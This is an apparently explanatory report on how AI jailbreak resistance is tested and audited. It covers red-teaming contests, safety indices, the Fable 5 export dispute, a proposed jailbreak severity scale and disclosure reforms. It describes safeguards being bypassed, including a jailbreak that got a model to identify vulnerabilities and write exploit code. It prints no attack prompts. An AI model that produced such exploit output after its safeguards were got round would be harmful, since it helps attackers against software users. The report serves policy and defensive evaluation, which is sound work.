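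*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that people could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day in the company's first competition, in September 2024. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, said that models have since become substantially more robust, but also that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill. Either change could explain a fall in break rates from one competition to the next.

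Gray Swan has close ties to the companies it grades. According to Kahn, it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release and runs private competitions for developers. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for its October 2026 prompt injection contest. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes helped write *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed an earlier competition.

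Gray Swan also sells Cygnal, a filter that blocks attacks on AI systems, and high break rates are good advertising for it. The tracker's December 2 changelog lists a prompt injection result for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company appears to grade something of its own alongside other firms' models.

These interests can conflict, since a firm may want its clients to look good and the problem to look serious. The tracker still meets the basic conditions for an independent test, because Gray Swan writes the benchmarks and says it publishes every result. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, so developers can't train on them, but outsiders can't check them either. An outside audit of a sample of items and grades would improve the tracker's credibility more than a policy on independence would.

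### Counting harmless requests

Of the four, only the Artificial Analysis Safety Index penalizes models in its main score for refusing harmless requests. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, described the index in *Toward a safer future*, published on December 1, 2026. The index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which uses common jailbreak techniques to disguise harmful requests. It pairs harmful and harmless requests about the same subjects, such as cyberattacks, weapons and self-harm. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on the first.

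A combined score can hide large differences in safety. Suppose that refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score 88.7. A model that refuses 88% and answers 90% would get the same score but let through six times as many harmful requests. Someone choosing a model for a public chatbot should look at the two rates separately.

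Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include. It ran open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters, to imitate a motivated person with a downloaded copy. This is a fair way to test that threat, but it makes the ranking hard to interpret because it compares complete systems with bare models. An open-weight model's score would understate the protection a hospital gets by hosting the model behind a good filter, and overstate the protection against a determined attacker who fine-tunes it to remove refusals, which the index doesn't test.

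The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves more sophisticated attacks for later versions. The firm developed the accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from two dozen other organizations. These partners include Gray Swan and several organizations that build models.

### Why the numbers don't convert

The four bodies of evidence overlap more than their names suggest. The UK AI Security Institute ran a competition with Gray Swan in spring 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and broke them 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025). The institute used data from that competition to show that more capable models are hardly any harder to attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes another contest, which the American institute also ran with Gray Swan. Agreement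 between these testers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between teams with separate attackers.

They do agree that open-weight models are easier to misuse. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that these models also did worst in Gray Swan's tests of how models behave as agents. Google's models did worse than OpenAI's in both FAR.AI's July test and the November benchmark figures above. The two sets of results cover different models, though, so they are evidence about the companies' habits more than about any product on sale.

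The testers' findings on biology conflict. The institute calls it one of the best-defended areas, and FAR.AI's random search found no universal biological jailbreak even for the two weak models. But on Gray Swan's benchmarks, all three of the newest models answered biological requests more often than chemical ones. FAR.AI's graders may have missed biological successes, or Gray Swan's biological requests may be milder and easier to get answered.

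A break rate doesn't show whether a universal jailbreak exists. A rate of 2.9% could mean that one attack in 35 always works and the rest never do, in which case FAR.AI would count that one attack as a universal jailbreak. It could also mean that every attack works about once in 35 tries, in which case FAR.AI would count none.

Hours can't be converted to dollars either. FAR.AI's prices cover payments for using the models but not labor, while the institute's hours are almost entirely labor. Multiplying seven hours by an expert's wage would give the cost of a person inventing a new attack, which FAR.AI's random search doesn't include. To relate the measures, testers would have to run all of them on the same version of a model, with the same requests and definition of success, before the developer changed its safeguards again.

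## The Fable 5 dispute and the case for independent testing

In June 2026 a US export order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models over a single jailbreak. The government and the company disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no shared measure to settle the question.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a program for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, one of those partners, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

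The government learned of Amazon's report and applied export controls to both models on June 12, barring foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

### How serious the jailbreak was

The technology newsletter Tech Brew reported the Trump administration's claim that the jailbreak could threaten national security and quoted cybersecurity experts who called the issue "significantly overblown". The Executive Brief's *White House and Anthropic pivot from export controls to AI security benchmarks*, citing POLITICO, says officials and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed about how severe the jailbreak was. Anthropic had called it "narrow" on the day of the order and said it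 gave attackers no more help than other public models did, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

Anthropic's main evidence was a comparison with weaker models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and others could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. If that is right, an attacker would have gained nothing from the outputs in Amazon's report. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and its announcement omits the number of attempts and how much help the weaker models received. The help matters because finding a flaw in a large program is much harder than recognizing it in a short passage that someone has already picked out.

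The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers asked for. The same method might have worked on harder problems that no weaker model could solve. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but the matching outputs alone can't show this.

Anthropic also argues that Amazon's method only got past the filters for requests within their safety margin. This margin consists of requests that are probably harmless but that Anthropic deliberately blocks so that the filters miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The argument fits the vulnerability finding, which Anthropic classed in a later post as low-risk when other models can do it too. It fits the exploit code less well, because the same post lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's filters should block, with no exception for exploits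 that other models can write. By Anthropic's own categories, then, the safeguard seems to have failed in at least one case, even if the failure did little harm.

A direct test could have settled most of this. Testers would collect vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and no widely available model can, then apply Amazon's method to Fable 5 and count how many it finds. If Fable 5 found none of 50, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the method works on fewer than about 6% of such vulnerabilities. If it found 20, the result would support the government's position. Testers would also need to record how many attempts each success took and how much expertise the attacker supplied, and to give the weaker models the same code, hints and number of tries.

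CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, was in a position to run such a test. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but gives no figures. A filter can be strong overall and still have one serious gap, so their assessment doesn't show how serious this gap was. FAR.AI's July result, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* summarizes, doesn't show that either, because a search for universal jailbreaks would not count a narrow one.

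Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's comparison was sound, the filter may have done little to limit what a determined user could obtain.

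### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale rates a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. The scale is modeled on CVSS, the scoring system security teams use to rank software flaws.

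These criteria closely resemble three of the four in a draft that Anthropic, a Forum member, had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported its publication on July 3. The draft shows how such a score can work.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
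| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

An assessor adds the four scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor can raise the result, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, no matter how broad or easy it is.

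Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell would have been serious when no other tool could find it. Today the same output would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Under this rule, the Fable 5 dispute would depend entirely on whether Anthropic's comparison with weaker models holds. If it does, Amazon's jailbreak is level 0. With the scale, the two sides would have known what to measure, but someone would still have had to measure it.

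A shared scale also leaves open who applies it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers currently grade the jailbreaks reported to them, often by unpublished rules. They argue that developers have a reason to grade low, because a serious jailbreak is bad publicity. Anthropic plans to use its draft scale to decide how quickly to respond to new findings, so the developer would be the first to grade them. A government that distrusted the grade would need its own access to check it.

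Anthropic's draft covers only cyberattacks, so it doesn't grade a jailbreak that extracts instructions for a biological weapon. It also rates jailbreaks individually, whereas FAR.AI's Minimal Standard applies to a model's safeguards as a whole. A model with one level 3 jailbreak may be safer than one with a hundred at level 2, and a developer's record of low scores may only mean that few people have looked for jailbreaks. The draft also doesn't set a level at which a government should restrict a model, which was the decision at issue in June.

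Security teams have had similar trouble with CVSS. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws on CVSS and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. A severity score by itself doesn't show how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw or what a team should do about it. EPSS estimates that likelihood, and SSVC helps the team decide how to respond.

### What keeps outsiders from testing well

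The testers best placed to check a developer's assessment often lack the time and access to do it. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also describes several teams sharing one connection to a model, with a limit on how fast they can send requests.

Such limits rule out some kinds of test. FAR.AI's random search took at least 40,000 requests per model before the later rounds. At a hypothetical limit of ten requests a minute, that would take almost three days nonstop. A small team of experts can achieve more with less testing, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.5, but it also needs time to check any fix.

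Money is another obstacle. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test using serious, unpublished flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, says these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". Axios relied on a handful of interviews, which can't show how common such treatment is. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute has a panel of outside experts grade AI companies. Its broader *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits, though it credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits.

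Researchers who test without an invitation face other risks. Trying to get harmful output breaks most developers' usage policies, and the legal protection that companies offer to people who report ordinary security flaws often doesn't cover jailbreaks. There are also few places to report a jailbreak, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must agree not to disclose their findings without consent, even after a fix. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programs they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

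Gleave runs FAR.AI, which would benefit from wider access, but the terms he and Barton-Cooper quote from the companies' programs support their complaint. They also credit Anthropic with a better channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks, which it opened after the Fable 5 order. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

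Many results therefore stay inside the industry. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share jailbreaks and other weaknesses, according to the group's *FMF Information Sharing*. This helps members fix their models, but customers don't learn how often those models fail. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR wrote that examples withheld from the public version made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

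### Three ways to open up testing

One remedy is for developers to publish results for the same tasks with and without safeguards. Suppose a model completes a share *U* of dangerous tasks with its safeguards off and a share *J* when skilled attackers work against them. The best widely available alternative completes a share *B*. The fraction of the model's added danger that attackers can recover is then

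(*J* − *B*) / (*U* − *B*)

If *U* is 60%, *B* is 20% and *J* is 24%, attackers recover a tenth of the gap between *U* and *B*. An attack success rate doesn't take *B* into account. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically assess a model's dangerous abilities first and its safeguards second. They should therefore already have much of the data for this calculation, but they would need to use the same tasks in both stages and publish the share of harmless requests their safeguards block.

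Legal protection would help researchers who have no agreement with the developer. The developer would promise not to sue or ban those who test in good faith, report their findings and follow set rules about harmful material. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers at once.

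In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a published standard and notify every affected company at the same time. It would then publish figures on how often each model fails and how long fixes take. They take the idea from CERT/CC, a center that has coordinated repairs to software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI into CERT/CC's process, although developers can still ignore the reports.

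Some evidence is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so auditors would need confidential access to it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three jobs that outsiders can do: check the developer's work, by repeating tests or examining the argument for releasing the model; attack the safeguards with their own methods; and lend expertise that the developer lacks. Only attacks using the auditor's own methods are likely to reveal a weakness that the developer never thought to test for. The Forum notes that a review of documents covers the intended design and may miss how the system performs in use.

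*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, goes further. Federal agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires, as they do for nuclear sites. Examiners would work inside the companies, much as federal supervisors do at large banks. They could watch decisions being made, whereas an outside team sees only the model it receives a few days before release.

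### Rules and promises so far

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Developers can show they comply with its AI Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code's safety chapter commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for suitable evaluators and can't find any. The second exception could matter a great deal because there are so few qualified testers.

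METR (2025) wrote a sample company framework drawn mainly from that chapter. The August 2025 version lists independent external assessments among its accountability measures, but METR doesn't believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels. A company could therefore follow the Code closely on paper and still have inadequate safeguards.

In the United States, most commitments are voluntary. As conditions of Fable 5's return, Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use, according to the law firm Steptoe. It has also offered government testers early access to new models and their safeguards, with staff to help them. This should improve official tests, but it doesn't oblige anyone to publish the results.

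The White House said on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before the standards are set. An audit of internal controls could also confirm that a company follows its procedures without anyone testing its models' safeguards by attacking them.

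Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### Objections to more testing

Publishing a working jailbreak gives it to attackers as well as defenders. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and respond by delaying publication and withholding the prompts. They also point to reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, so secrecy among researchers won't keep the skill from everyone who would misuse it. A delay works well for a model on the developer's servers, but much less well for an open-weight model, because the developer can't fix downloaded copies. The case for withholding the details permanently is therefore stronger for open-weight models.

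A second worry is that developers will train their models on any public test, so that scores rise while safeguards stay weak. Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that when every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark. Private test items like Gray Swan's avoid this, and their owner could publish old items as it replaces them so that outsiders can check them. Training against a known jailbreak is still worthwhile because it closes a real gap, but Anthropic's 99% on the Amazon technique is not evidence about the next jailbreak.

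The hardest objection to answer is that an auditor chosen and paid by a developer may avoid findings that would lose it the next contract. Even without that pressure, a test can be weak. The firm Anthropic hired to test Auto Mode used attacks that had been optimized for an older model. The Forum lists independence of judgment as a mark of a good assessment, but its members still decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply those assessors look. A government could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a common levy on developers. Developers could then no longer choose their auditors, but the auditors would still need their cooperation to get access to the model, its logs and the people who built it.
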